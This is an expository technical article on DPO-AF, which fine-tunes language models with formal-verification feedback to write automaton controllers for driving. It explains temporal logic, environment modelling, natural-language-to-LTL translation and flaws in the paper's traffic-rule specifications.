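# Fine-tuning language models with formal verification to produce automaton controllers

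## What the method does and the ideas it rests on

A controller is the part of a system that chooses its actions, such as whether a self-driving car should stop, go straight or turn at each moment. Language models can write a plan for a controller in ordinary English. A group at the University of Texas at Austin has developed a method that converts these plans into small state machines, checks the machines against traffic rules with a verification program, and trains the language model on the results. The method is called direct preference optimization via automated feedback, or DPO-AF. This kind of training usually relies on human raters to pick the better of two answers, but DPO-AF uses the verification program instead.

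When the researchers asked Llama2-7B, a small open-weight model from Meta, how to turn right at a traffic light, it produced five plausible steps: watch the light; when it turns green, start moving forward; look left for oncoming traffic; if there is none, check for pedestrians on the right; if it is safe, turn. Nobody can prove that a car following these steps will never turn into another car, because they don't specify what happens if, for example, the light changes between the fourth step and the fifth. In *Automaton-Based Representations of Task Knowledge from Generative Language Models*, Yang, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) make the general point that a language model's text is not formally verifiable, so it can't be used directly where correctness matters.

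The usual way to improve such answers is to have people compare them and to train the model on their preferences. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, object that this takes a lot of labour and money, and Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2024), in the slides of a conference talk, add that human feedback is subjective and inconsistent. People also overlook rare cases, and the five steps fail in one. Suppose the car has looked left, found the road clear and moved on to checking for pedestrians when the light goes back to red and a car arrives from the left. The last step doesn't send the controller back to look again, so the car turns. The verification program found this sequence, and the researchers argue that a human reader could hardly have caught it. That is plausible, but they did not test it with human raters.

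### The procedure in outline

DPO-AF requires people to supply an environment model and a set of specifications. The environment model lists the situations the car can meet and which situation can follow which. The specifications are the rules the car must obey, written as temporal logic formulas. The researchers sample several answers from the language model for each driving task, then have the same model reword each answer in a fixed vocabulary of observations and actions. GLM2FSA, the algorithm from the group's 2022 paper, turns each reworded answer into an automaton controller. The model checker NuSMV then checks whether the controller, combined with the environment model as a product automaton, satisfies each specification. Of two answers to the same task, the one whose controller satisfies more specifications is preferred. The researchers use these pairs to fine-tune the language model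 with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

When nobody can write an environment model, a variant of the method runs the controller in a driving simulator and uses the share of recorded runs that satisfy each rule instead of the formal verification result.

Yunhao Yang, Neel Bhatt and Tyler Ingebrand, who contributed equally, wrote the paper with William Ward, Steven Carr, Zhangyang Wang and Ufuk Topcu. They released it as a preprint in October 2023 and published it in 2024 at MLSys, a conference on machine learning systems.

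### Propositions, transition systems and automata

An atomic proposition is a statement that is true or false at each time step, such as "green traffic light" or "car from left". A transition system, which Yang and colleagues write as M = ⟨Γ, Q, δ, λ⟩, describes an environment. Q is the set of states, δ specifies which states can follow which, λ labels each state with the propositions true there, and Γ is the set of possible labels. With n propositions there are 2ⁿ possible labels, since each proposition can be true or false.

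A model of a traffic light needs three propositions: red, green and yellow. These allow eight possible labels, but a working light shows exactly one colour at a time, so only three states remain. The arrows run from red to green, green to yellow and yellow to red. The DPO-AF paper uses the same example but reverses the arrows. It gives the order as red, green, yellow, red, then lists arrows from green to red, red to yellow and yellow to green. The error does not affect the experiments, but a model checker could not have detected it, because the checker examines only the environment model, not a real traffic light.

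A controller has to react to its surroundings, so its automaton has inputs and outputs. It is a finite state automaton ⟨Σ, A, Q, q₀, δ⟩, with input symbols Σ, output symbols A, states Q, a starting state q₀ and a function δ that records which transitions between states exist. An input symbol is the set of propositions true at that moment. An output symbol is a set of actions, or the empty symbol ε for "do nothing". Each transition has a condition and an output, and if the condition holds, the controller may give that output and take the transition. The definition allows several transitions out of one state under the same input, so a single controller can behave in many ways.

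Take a controller with two states for driving straight across at the light. In q₀ it waits. While the light is not green it outputs "stop" and stays in q₀; when the light is green it outputs "go straight" and moves to q₁, where it has finished and outputs ε for ever. If the light starts at red, controller and light together produce this run:

{red, stop}, {green, go straight}, {yellow}, {red}, {green}, …

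A run is an infinite sequence of such sets, and the specifications are statements about runs.

### Linear temporal logic

The specifications use linear temporal logic (LTL), which goes back to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977), Pnueli focused mainly on programs that run side by side, but his framework covered any system that changes in discrete steps, and he mentioned robot-driving programs as one case.

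In the grammar of linear temporal logic, every atomic proposition is a formula. If φ and ψ are formulas, then so are ¬φ ("not"), φ ∨ ψ ("or"), ○φ ("next") and φ U ψ ("until"). "And" (∧) and "if … then" (→) are defined from "not" and "or" in the usual way. *Linear Temporal Logic* (Katoen, 2007) also defines the temporal operators ◇φ ("eventually") as short for true U φ and □φ ("always") as short for ¬◇¬φ.

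| Operator | Holds at a moment if | Driving formula | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ○φ | φ holds at the next moment | □(yellow → ○red) | Whenever the light is yellow, it is red at the next moment |
| φ U ψ | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every moment until then | stop U green | The car stays stopped until the light is green, and the light does turn green |
| ◇φ | φ holds now or at some later moment | ◇ turn right | Sooner or later the car turns right |
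| □φ | φ holds now and at every later moment | □(¬green → ¬go straight) | The car never goes straight while the light is not green |

These operators express the order of events but not how much time passes between them. Pnueli deliberately set aside whether a system responds within ten milliseconds or ten seconds. A rule such as "brake within two seconds" can't be translated directly unless the environment model ties its steps to a clock.

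One of the rules in the driving experiments is □(pedestrian → ◇ stop), which means that whenever there is a pedestrian, the car eventually stops. The example below applies the rule to a run of four moments, the last of which repeats forever because LTL formulas are evaluated on infinite runs.

| Moment | True at this moment | Does "pedestrian → ◇ stop" hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | go straight | Yes: no pedestrian |
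| 1 | pedestrian, go straight | Yes: the car stops at moment 2 |
| 2 | pedestrian, stop | Yes: "eventually" includes the present |
| 3, repeating | go straight | Yes: no pedestrian |

The inner formula holds at every moment, so the "always" formula holds on the run. If the car also went straight at moment 2, no stop would ever follow, so the inner formula would fail at moments 1 and 2 and the whole rule would fail. The original run satisfies the rule even though the car drives on at moment 1 with a pedestrian present, because "eventually" doesn't limit how long the car can take to stop.

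A system satisfies an LTL formula only if every one of its runs does, so it can fail both a formula and its negation. For example, a controller that may either turn right or wait forever satisfies neither ◇ turn right nor ¬◇ turn right.

### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally distinguishes safety properties, rules of the form "this never happens", from liveness properties, rules of the form "this happens eventually". A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it reaches a point after which no continuation can satisfy it. "Never turn right while a car is coming from the left" is a safety property because turning right even once in that situation breaks it. A rule is a liveness property if every finite stretch of behaviour can be continued into a run that satisfies it. The pedestrian rule above is a liveness property because the car could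 still stop, however long it has kept driving.

Many rules combine safety and liveness. The formula "stop U green" has a safety part (the car does nothing but stop before the light is green) and a liveness part (the light eventually turns green). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be split this way. Yang and colleagues' 2024 slides include an example with two traffic lights, □◇g₁ ∧ □◇g₂ ∧ □(¬g₁ ∨ ¬g₂). It means that each light is green again and again, and the two are never green together.

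A controller's rule book needs both safety and liveness properties. Katoen (2007) notes in *Safety and Liveness Properties* that doing nothing easily fulfils a safety property. For example, a car that never leaves its parking space will never turn into traffic. Liveness rules exclude that solution, but no finite recording can refute them, and a simulator produces only finite recordings. Adding a deadline solves this problem. "The car stops within three moments" is a safety property, because a recording of three moments without a stop refutes it.

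### What a model checker decides

A model checker takes a finite system and a formula and decides whether every run of the system satisfies the formula. Pnueli's later definition, quoted in the slides of the Beihang International Summer School's *Introduction to Model-Checking* (2018), describes the method as an exhaustive enumeration, explicit or implicit, of the reachable states and the behaviours that pass through them. Unlike testing, which tries only some runs, model checking covers all of them, even when there are infinitely many, because they pass through only finitely many states.

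The checker returns yes or no. With a "no", it also returns a counterexample, a run that breaks the rule, like the one in which the light turned red and a car appeared from the left. The lecture slides *Model Checking* list a third outcome, "unknown", for when there are so many states that the checker runs out of memory.

DPO-AF uses only the yes-or-no result, so the counterexample plays no part in the ranking. The counterexample does help a human reader understand a failure, and Yang and colleagues used it in their 2022 work to revise their questions to the language model.

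### Verifiable, verified and correct by construction

A controller is verifiable if it is in a form that a model checker can examine. An automaton is verifiable in this sense even if its behavior is unsafe. A controller is verified, with respect to certain rules and a certain environment model, once it has passed the check. It is correct by construction if the procedure that produced it cannot produce a controller that breaks the rules, so it needs no later check. Reactive synthesis, which computes a controller directly from the specifications, is the standard example of such a procedure.

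Any answer that GLM2FSA converts into an automaton can be checked against the rules, but it may not pass. The five-step right turn failed, but after fine-tuning, the language model gave a three-step answer to the same question, and its controller passed every rule. DPO-AF still does not make controllers correct by construction. Fine-tuning changes how likely the language model is to give each answer, and nothing in the training brings the probability of a bad answer to zero. According to Yang, Bhatt and colleagues in the MLSys version, the share of specifications that the controllers satisfy rose from 60% to 90%, a large gain that leaves some violations. Anyone who wanted to use a controller from the trained model would have to run the model checker on that controller first.

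Even then, the result is about the environment model. The researchers prove that it carries over to the real system if the environment model contains every transition the real system allows. They acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds if some are missing.

### What people still provide

The researchers describe DPO-AF as fully automated and contrast it with earlier methods that keep humans in the loop. This is true of the ranking, where the saving is real: human ranking takes more labour with every pair of answers, and the driving experiment used about 3,000 pairs. Most of the remaining work comes once for each domain. People supply:

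- the environment models, which experts write or take from system manuals (in the driving experiments, one for each of five road situations, from an ordinary traffic light to a roundabout);
- the specifications, which a task designer writes or takes from an existing rule book (15 traffic rules);
- the vocabulary that comes out of these two, with ten propositions such as "opposite car" and four actions (stop, turn left, turn right, go straight);
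- the driving tasks and the wording of the prompts;
- the keywords, such as "if" and "wait", and the grammar by which GLM2FSA reads a sentence as a condition or an action;
- the decision to rank answers by a plain count, in which breaking the rule against turning into a car costs as much as breaking any other.

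## Modelling the environment

The five-step right-turn controller failed its check because the environment model included a state with a red light and a car coming from the left. Without that state, no car would have been present when the controller turned, and it would have satisfied the rule it broke. Whether a controller passes therefore depends on which situations the model's builder includes and which transitions the builder allows between them.

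### From propositions to states

Yang and colleagues give a procedure for building the model, Algorithm 1 of the DPO-AF paper. It starts from a system whose possible transitions are known:

1. Choose a set P of propositions that describe the system.
2. Create one state for each combination of true and false propositions, which makes 2^|P| states, and label it with the propositions that are true there.
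3. For every ordered pair of states, add a transition if the system can go from the first to the second.
4. Delete every state that has no transition in or out.

Step 3 examines 64 ordered pairs of the traffic light's eight states, including each state paired with itself. Only three pairs get a transition, and step 4 deletes the states that a working light never shows. If the light can stay red for more than one moment, the model also needs a transition from red to itself.

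Step 4 keeps a state that has outgoing transitions but no incoming ones. DPO-AF checks a controller from every state of the model, so such a state still counts as a starting point. Step 4 also keeps dead ends, which have incoming transitions but no outgoing ones. Dead ends can hide errors from the builder. The specifications concern infinite runs, so anything that happens only on the way into a dead end goes unchecked.

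Each extra proposition doubles the number of states and quadruples the number of ordered pairs of states. The ten driving propositions give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and 1,024² = 1,048,576 pairs, and twenty would give over a million states and about 1.1 trillion pairs. Even a million pairs are too many to decide one at a time, so the builder needs general rules, such as "exactly one colour is on", that decide many pairs at once.

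The models in the driving experiment are much smaller. The model of the ordinary traffic light has five states, the light with a left-turn arrow three, the two-way stop sign six, and the roundabout and the wide median four each. The median model has a state for every combination of a car from the left and a car from the right, but the two traffic-light models omit some combinations. In the ordinary light's model, for example, cars come from the left only when the light is not green. Yang and colleagues then merged the five models into one model of the whole driving system.

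### Allowing every transition

Yang and colleagues also describe a conservative alternative: keep every state and add a transition from each state to every state, including itself. The traffic light then has eight states and 64 transitions, including states in which all three colours are on or none is. The builder doesn't need to know how the system works, and no transition between states defined by the chosen propositions can be missing. A controller that satisfies a rule in this model also satisfies it in any smaller model with the same propositions, because all the smaller model's runs have already been checked. But the extra transitions can't make up for a missing proposition. For example, none of the ten driving propositions covers cyclists or ambulances.

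Yang and colleagues mention the computation needed for verification as a drawback. The automaton for the five-step right turn has six states, so the product automaton has at most 30 states with the five-state light model and 6,144 with the full one. NuSMV can handle far more states, but the maximum doubles with each added proposition.

The conservative model also causes false alarms, which are failures on runs that could never happen. Suppose a controller goes straight whenever green is on, and a rule forbids going straight while red is on. The controller obeys the rule when the light works, but it fails in the conservative model because that model allows red and green to be on together.

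Liveness rules cause more trouble. One of the 15 traffic rules requires a car at a stop sign to move off eventually if there is no traffic from either side. In the conservative model, a careful controller that looks again and stops for any traffic breaks this rule, because traffic could start and never end, while a controller that drives off without looking satisfies it. DPO-AF counts satisfied rules, so this false alarm lowers the more careful answer's score by one.

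The group's follow-up on robot programs, *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (Yang, Ward and colleagues, 2024), uses the conservative model throughout. This is practical because the robots need few propositions. The model for an outdoor robot that observes only "pedestrian" has two states and four transitions, and the model for an indoor robot that observes "person" and "backpack" has four states and sixteen.

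The extra transitions exposed real faults in these experiments. One program made the outdoor robot stop for a pedestrian and then drive on without looking again, and the checker found a run in which a second pedestrian arrives just after the stop. Another program made the indoor robot ask a second person for help with a backpack that the first person had already taken. All the rules are safety rules, so false alarms about endless waiting don't arise.

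### Environments that react to the controller

In a DPO-AF model, the environment changes independently of the controller's actions. The model's transition function, δ: Q × Q → {0, 1}, takes only two states. In the earlier GLM2FSA work, Yang and colleagues used δ: Q × A × Q → {0, 1}, where A is the set of possible controller outputs, so the next state depends on the action. They also added a proposition called "goal".

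The code for crossing a road has a model with three states. The model stays in its initial state until the pedestrian crosses. Crossing when no car is coming leads to the goal state, and crossing in front of a car leads to a sink state, which the model can't leave. The rule ◇ goal therefore excludes controllers that never cross and those that cross into traffic.

A builder can turn a manual into a model of this kind. For the task of restarting a modem and a router, Yang and colleagues used instructions from the internet provider Spectrum, which require a wait after each device comes back on. GPT-3's steps included no waits. The checker found that they led to a sink state because the wait for the modem was missing. After the user corrected that, the checker found the same problem with the router. If the manual were wrong and the waits were unnecessary, a controller that skipped them would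 still fail the check.

DPO-AF can't test the consequences of actions in this way. In its product automaton, each step's label includes the controller's action, but the environment's next state depends only on its current state. Yang and colleagues describe the product as showing how actions change the model's states, but their definition doesn't allow this. The definition also includes "goal" among the possible labels, although no action can bring the goal about.

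The checker can therefore determine whether the controller eventually outputs "turn right", but not whether the car ends up in the street on the right. Safety rules have to forbid combinations of a situation and an action, such as turning right while a car is coming from the left. An advantage of the simpler design is that one model of a traffic light works for every task at that light, whereas the road-crossing model works only for crossing the road.

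When engineers have equations for a system, they can compute a model that reacts to actions instead of writing one by hand. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) divides a continuous system into finitely many abstract states before anyone specifies a task. The transitions between these states depend on the control input, and a formal relation between the two systems ensures that a controller designed for the abstract system also works on the original. This approach suits a vehicle's own motion, but engineers don't have such equations for pedestrians and other drivers, so someone would still have to decide what they might do.

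### The left-turn model and its hidden assumptions

For a left turn at a light with a turn arrow, the fine-tuned language model gave three steps: approach the light and observe the arrow; if the arrow is not green, stop; if it is green, turn left. The resulting controller never checks for traffic. Yang and colleagues report that it satisfies all 15 rules in the three-state model for this light. The first three rows of the table below are the states of that model, where, following the paper's definition, anything not listed in a label is false. The last three rows are situations the model leaves out.

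| Situation | In the model? | Controller's action | Does a rule forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow not green, no traffic | Yes | Stop | No |
| Arrow not green, opposing car or pedestrian on the left | Yes | Stop | No |
| Arrow green, no traffic | Yes | Turn left | No |
| Arrow green, car from the left | No | Turn left | Yes, rule 9 |
| Arrow green, opposing car | No | Turn left | No |
| Arrow green, car from the right | No | Turn left | No |

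In the model, the road is always empty when the controller turns, because no driver runs a red light. The model reasonably describes how a turn arrow should work, but the theorem that extends a verification result to the real system requires the model to include everything the real system allows. If the model also had a state with a green arrow and a car coming from the left, and a transition into that state, the controller would fail rule 9, which forbids turning left or right while a car is coming from the left. Adding an opposing car or a car from the right would not cause a failure, because rules 2 and 12, which cover these cars during a left turn, apply only when the arrow is not green. Catching those cases would require changing both the model and the rules.

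The answer from before fine-tuning checked for oncoming traffic, but its controller failed verification. The controller waits for the green arrow, then waits for a gap, then turns without checking the arrow again. By then the arrow may have gone out and an opposing car may have set off. Fine-tuning removed this fault, but the new answer also drops the check for traffic, which the environment model does not penalise.

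Yang and colleagues name rule 12 as the rule the earlier controller broke. But in a model with no cars from the left or right, every violation of rule 12 involves an opposing car, so it also violates rule 2. Either they named only one of the broken rules, or they checked the controller against a different model from the one they printed.

The same appendix contains NuSMV code for the left turn, whose environment is different again. The code declares nine propositions about the road and places no limits on them, so any combination can follow any other, as in the conservative model. In this environment, the fine-tuned controller can break rule 9 if the arrow is green at one moment and, at the next, the controller turns left just as a car comes from the left. The two sample rules printed with the code don't cover this case.

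In the GLM2FSA code for crossing a road, Yang and colleagues wrote the assumptions into the formula, which has the form "assumptions → guarantees". One assumption, □◇¬ car come, is that gaps in the traffic keep recurring, which prevents false alarms in which traffic never stops. Another is that no car comes onto the crossing while the pedestrian light is green. The left-turn model trusts other drivers in the same way, but here the assumption is explicit, so a reader can delete it and run the check again.

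### Models written by language models

Writing formal models takes expert time, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) uses one to translate plans from English into NuSMV models and LTL properties. *PAT-Agent* (2025) has one build a system model from an English description, then uses counterexamples from a model checker to revise the model until it meets the user's requirements. This kind of revision makes sense for a system that someone is still designing, but it would be a bad way to build an environment model, because removing dangerous situations from the model would also eliminate the counterexamples.

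Two recent studies test language models on TLA+, a language for describing systems in which many parts run at once. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) warns that errors in generated text may surface only during verification, and *TLA+-Bench* (2026) uses a model checker to grade specifications written from English descriptions. But a specification can run without errors and satisfy its rules while describing the wrong system.

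*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this kind of error by comparing models with logs from real software. The benchmark covers eleven systems. It checks whether a generated model has valid syntax, whether it runs, whether it allows the steps recorded in the logs, and whether it satisfies rules that the software should obey.

Given the source code, all four language models in the study wrote models of a spinlock, a simple lock that makes programs wait their turn, that ran without errors. Claude Sonnet 4's model also matched all the recorded actions. The Raft code in Etcd, a distributed database, was much harder. Only Claude Sonnet 4 produced a model that could be compared with recordings, and it satisfied 69% of the rules but reproduced only 8% of the software's actions without a mismatch. When Claude Sonnet 4 translated the code statement by statement instead, the figures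 rose to 92% and 15%, so satisfying the rules is weak evidence that a model is right.

Cheng and colleagues also observed language models imitating well-known TLA+ models from their training data and missing what was particular to the system. An agent given recordings but no code failed to produce a model that passed the runtime test. This is discouraging for building an environment model from simulator runs alone, though the language models date from mid-2025 and newer ones may do better.

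*Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026), which uses the same benchmark to compare specification languages, describes comparison with recordings as a minority approach. Yang and colleagues suggest using runs of the real or simulated driving system to check whether a model is complete, but they don't report such a test. A recorded step that the model doesn't allow would prove that a transition is missing. But the recordings would have to include bad driving, because a simulator in which every car stops at red lights would never produce the car from the left that the left-turn model lacks.

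## Writing and testing the specifications

The model checker examines the runs that the environment model allows and counts a run as a failure if it violates a specification. It does not test whether a formula expresses what its author meant. In DPO-AF, a badly written formula also affects training, because the model is trained to prefer the answer whose controller satisfies more formulas.

A rule can come from a traffic code, from the system's designer, or from a program that translates English into temporal logic. Traffic codes carry the most authority, but they are written for people who already know what "yield" means, so someone has to restate each rule in the vocabulary of the environment model. In their work on robot programs, Yang and colleagues assume that the designer supplies the rules and the list of functions the robot can call. Automatic translation could save experts time,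 and several groups have measured how often it goes wrong.

### Translating English into temporal logic

A sentence that sounds clear can have several formal readings. "If there is ever a pedestrian, never turn right" could mean any of these:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ◇ pedestrian → □ ¬turn right | If a pedestrian appears at any point, the car never turns right, not even before the pedestrian appears |
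| □(pedestrian → □ ¬turn right) | Once a pedestrian has appeared, the car never turns right again |
| □(pedestrian → ¬turn right) | The car doesn't turn right while a pedestrian is present |

A driving instructor would mean the last one. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives a benchmark instruction with a similar structure, "if at some time (prop_1), never (prop_2)". Its method accepts a translation with the form that rules out right turns even before the pedestrian appears.

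Researchers usually count a translation as correct if it is logically equivalent to a reference formula, so two ways of writing the same rule both pass. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) used this test to compare two frontier models with small translators they had trained to run on a robot's own hardware. They ran each frontier model once, with GPT-6 Astra on a low setting.

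| Benchmark | Instructions | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B | Schön and colleagues' translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot errands among numbered places and objects | 678 | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.1% | 80.0% |
| Statements about five colours, with formula structures absent from the training data | 1,992 | 74.0% | 73.3% | 52.2% | 66.3% |
| Commands to a mine rover | 599 | 97.2% | 96.2% | 83.6% | 95.4% |

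Their own translator selects operators and propositions from lists instead of generating text, so it always produces a well-formed formula, though it may be the wrong one. When it works from a fixed catalogue of patterns such as "visit" and "avoid", it also can't express a rule that the catalogue lacks.

The rover commands combine familiar patterns, while the colour statements nest operators inside one another. Bayat and colleagues, who wrote the colour statements, found that success falls as formulas become more deeply nested and their equivalent automata grow. The length of the English sentence was a less consistent predictor. Traffic rules are probably near the easy end, since most of the driving formulas below contain one "always" and at most one "eventually". But errors accumulate over a rule book. If mistakes were independent, a translator that is right 97.2% of the time would translate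 all of 15 rules correctly about 65% of the time, and one that is right 91% of the time would do so about 24% of the time.

### Guarantees and abstention

Two methods try to give the translation a statistical guarantee using conformal prediction, which uses examples with known answers to work out how confident a model must be before anyone relies on it.

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds the formula one symbol at a time. At each step, it prompts a language model several times for the next operator or proposition and uses the share of answers that agree as the model's confidence. In the paper's example, a robot must pick up a red box. After the method discards an invalid answer and merges "red box" with "red package", the red box has 75% of the answers and a green bottle 25%. If only one candidate passes the calibrated threshold, the method takes it. If several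 pass, a second language model answers the same question, and the method keeps the candidates that pass for both models. If more than one remains, the user chooses.

The user sets the success rate in advance, and the guarantee covers new instructions drawn from the same distribution as the calibration examples. Sundarsingh and colleagues report, for example, a 99% success rate with a user intervention rate of 0.378%. In one comparison, adding the second model cut the share of formulas that needed the user's help from 36.5% to 4%. The method relies on the user to recognise the right symbol, which is hard for someone who can't read temporal logic.

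Wang and colleagues leave the translator alone and decide afterwards whether to accept its formula. They first screen out instructions that look unlike the calibration examples. For the rest, they have a language model turn the formula back into English, and another judge whether the result matches the original instruction. They also run the translator five times and measure how often the formulas agree. The two measurements make up a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and the method accepts any formula that scores at or below a threshold τ. It picks the largest τ for which

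n/(n+1) · R(τ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of calibration examples, R(τ) is the share of them that τ would accept although they are wrong, and α is the user's risk budget. On average, the probability that a formula is both wrong and accepted then stays within α.

That probability is a share of all instructions, including the rejected ones. In signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with time limits, the method accepted 34.7% of formulas at a budget of 10%. Up to 29% of the accepted formulas could therefore be wrong (10 divided by 34.7), which is far too many for a rule book.

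The starting point was worse for LTL, where GPT-5.2, with twenty examples in its prompt, got 50% to 65% of translations wrong, depending on the difficulty level. With the three levels pooled, no threshold met the 10% budget, so the method rejected everything. Calibrating each level separately worked better, and no result clearly exceeded its budget in any of 18 settings. Wang and colleagues' baseline, standard conformal calibration, exceeded the budget in 13 of them. They describe ConformalNL2LTL as complementary to their approach and do not test against it.

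Differences in benchmarks and models may help explain why these error rates seem inconsistent with the frontier models' scores above. Wang and colleagues also found 114 instructions in their benchmark with conflicting reference formulas. An older model fine-tuned for the task errs only about 2% of the time, so many of GPT-5.2's errors probably come from conventions that a translator learns by training on similar data. Repeated sampling doesn't reliably expose such errors. In signal temporal logic, 37.5% of the translations on which repeated samples agreed were still wrong.

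Neither guarantee is worth the effort for a rule book the size of DPO-AF's. Wang and colleagues calibrated on 200 examples per difficulty level, and an expert could write 15 formulas in much less time than it takes to collect 200 sentences with correct translations. Turning each formula back into English is still an easy way to check it, even without the statistics.

Another approach is to check the translated formula against a safety rule. Li, Tian and Zhong (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, had GPT-4 translate 50 sets of driving directions. A program then tested whether every run that satisfies the translation also satisfies the safety rule. If a run did not, language models used it as a counterexample to revise the translation. At first 98% of the translations broke the rule. After revision none did, because the system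 outputs only formulas that pass. It produced no output for 14 of the 50 tasks.

The worked example shows how a formula can pass without becoming safer. The directions begin with 200 metres straight ahead, but the final formula only requires that the car either goes straight for 200 metres at some point or never does, which is true of every run. The safety rule is also faulty. Read literally, it requires the car to be arriving at its destination at every moment of any journey on which it never turns right while driving straight. Ordinary journeys break this rule, so the 98% is a poor measure of the quality of the translations.

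### The 15 driving rules

Yang and colleagues use the same 15 formulas for every driving task. Eight of them forbid an action in some situation, three require the car to stop eventually, three require it to do something other than stop, and one requires it to always be doing something. The table keeps the paper's numbering and writes rule 12 in a shorter equivalent form.

| No. | Formula | In words |
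|---|---|---|
| | **Forbidden actions** | |
| 2 | □(opposite car ∧ ¬green left-turn light → ¬turn left) | No left turn in front of an opposing car unless the arrow is green |
| 3 | □(¬green traffic light → ¬go straight) | No going straight unless the light is green |
| 5 | □(car from left ∨ pedestrian at right → ¬turn right) | No right turn with a car from the left or a pedestrian on the right |
| 9 | □(car from left → ¬(turn left ∨ turn right)) | No turn in either direction with a car from the left |
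| 11 | □(turn right ∧ ¬green traffic light → ¬car from left) | A right turn without a green light only if no car comes from the left |
| 12 | □(turn left ∧ ¬green left-turn light → ¬(opposite car ∨ car from left ∨ car from right)) | A left turn without a green arrow only if no car comes from any side |
| 14 | □(go straight → ¬pedestrian in front) | No going straight with a pedestrian in front |
| 15 | □(turn right ∧ stop sign → ¬car from left) | A right turn at a stop sign only if no car comes from the left |
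| | **Stopping** | |
| 1 | □(pedestrian → ◇ stop) | Whenever there is a pedestrian, the car eventually stops |
| 4 | □(stop sign → ◇ stop) | Whenever there is a stop sign, the car eventually stops |
| 8 | □(¬green traffic light → ◇ stop) | Whenever the light is not green, the car eventually stops |
| | **Moving** | |
| 7 | ◇(green traffic light ∨ green left-turn light) → ◇ ¬stop | If a light or arrow is ever green, the car at some point does something other than stop |
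| 10 | □(green traffic light → ◇ ¬stop) | Whenever the light is green, the car eventually does something other than stop |
| 13 | □(stop sign ∧ ¬car from left ∧ ¬car from right → ◇ ¬stop) | At a stop sign with no car from either side, the car eventually does something other than stop |
| | **Always acting** | |
| 6 | □(stop ∨ go straight ∨ turn left ∨ turn right) | The car is always doing one of the four actions |

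### Scoring controllers that ignore the road

One way to test a rule book is to score obviously bad controllers. The calculations in the rest of this section are new, but they use only the formulas and models printed in the DPO-AF paper. The table below gives the scores of five controllers that observe nothing, in the conservative environment where any situation can follow any other.

| Controller | Rules broken | Rules satisfied |
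|---|---|---|
| Always stops | 7, 10, 13 | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| Always goes straight | 1, 3, 4, 8, 14 | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| Always turns left | 1, 2, 4, 8, 9, 12 | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| Always turns right | 1, 4, 5, 8, 9, 11, 15 | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Alternates between stopping and going straight | 3, 14 | 13 of 15 (87%) |

Before fine-tuning, the language model's controllers satisfied about 60% of the rules. A controller that keeps the car parked satisfies more, and so does one that always drives straight ahead. The alternating controller comes close to the 90% reported after fine-tuning, even though it runs red lights and hits pedestrians. It scores well because the six stopping and moving rules don't specify when the car must stop or move, so a car that keeps doing both satisfies all of them.

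The comparison with the published percentages is rough because the researchers' own models leave out many situations, which can only help the blind controllers. At a roundabout, which has no lights or stop signs, the parked car satisfies all 15 rules.

The score alone can't distinguish better driving from more frequent stopping. When DPO-AF compares two answers to the same task, an answer whose controller keeps the car stopped ranks above any answer that breaks four rules. This doesn't mean that the fine-tuned model learned to keep the car stopped, since its left-turn controller does turn left.

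The formulas also don't check whether the controller performs the requested task. If the language model is asked for a controller that turns right and produces one that goes straight, the controller loses no points for that mistake.

### Overlapping rules

Some of the rules follow from others. Rule 9 forbids every turn while a car is coming from the left. Rule 11 forbids right turns in that situation when the light is not green, and rule 15 forbids them at a stop sign, so any controller that satisfies rule 9 satisfies both. Rule 2 follows from rule 12. Both forbid a left turn in front of an opposing car without a green arrow, and rule 12 also covers cars from the left and right. Rules 5 and 9 overlap, but neither implies the other.

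As a result, some faults lower the score more than others. If a car at a stop sign turns right in front of a car coming from the left, it breaks rules 5, 9, 11 and 15, because there is no green light, and loses four points. Driving straight into a pedestrian on a green light breaks only rule 14 and loses one point. If two answers differed only in which of these faults they had, DPO-AF would train the language model to prefer the answer with the pedestrian collision.

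Repeating a rule can be a deliberate way to give it more weight, but there is no obvious reason to choose these weights.

### Weak, missing and overbroad rules

A car that stops only after hitting the pedestrian still satisfies Rule 1, because "eventually" sets no deadline. Rule 4 has the same weakness, so a car can satisfy it by driving past the stop sign and stopping later. The later robot work uses a stricter form, □(pedestrian → ○¬publish velocity), which forbids the robot from driving in the time step after it sees a pedestrian.

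The largest gap in the rules concerns left turns. Rule 5 protects pedestrians from right turns and rule 14 protects them from cars going straight, but no rule forbids turning left into a pedestrian on a green arrow. No rule forbids it on a red arrow either, because rules 2 and 12 mention only cars. Those two rules also allow a left turn on a red arrow whenever the road is empty. One of the sample formulas printed with the paper's NuSMV code would forbid left turns on a red arrow, since it allows them only on a green or flashing arrow, but it isn't among the 15 rules and refers to a variable that the code doesn't declare.

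Rule 3 has the opposite problem. At a junction without a traffic light, the proposition "green traffic light" is false, so the rule forbids going straight there. A car breaks the rule if it stops at a stop sign, waits for a gap and drives across. The rule was presumably written with only light-controlled junctions in mind, and adding "there is a traffic light" to the condition would fix the formula.

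### Training on a wrong rule

The robot-program work contains a more serious case. Its second formula is

□(¬(pedestrian ∨ car ∨ ¬stop sign) → ○¬stop).

The part in brackets is false exactly when there is a stop sign but no pedestrian or car, so in that case the formula forbids the robot from stopping at the next moment. This may be a misprint, though the paper doesn't mention it. Without the negation in front of "stop sign", the formula would forbid stopping when there is no stop sign, pedestrian or car, which makes sense.

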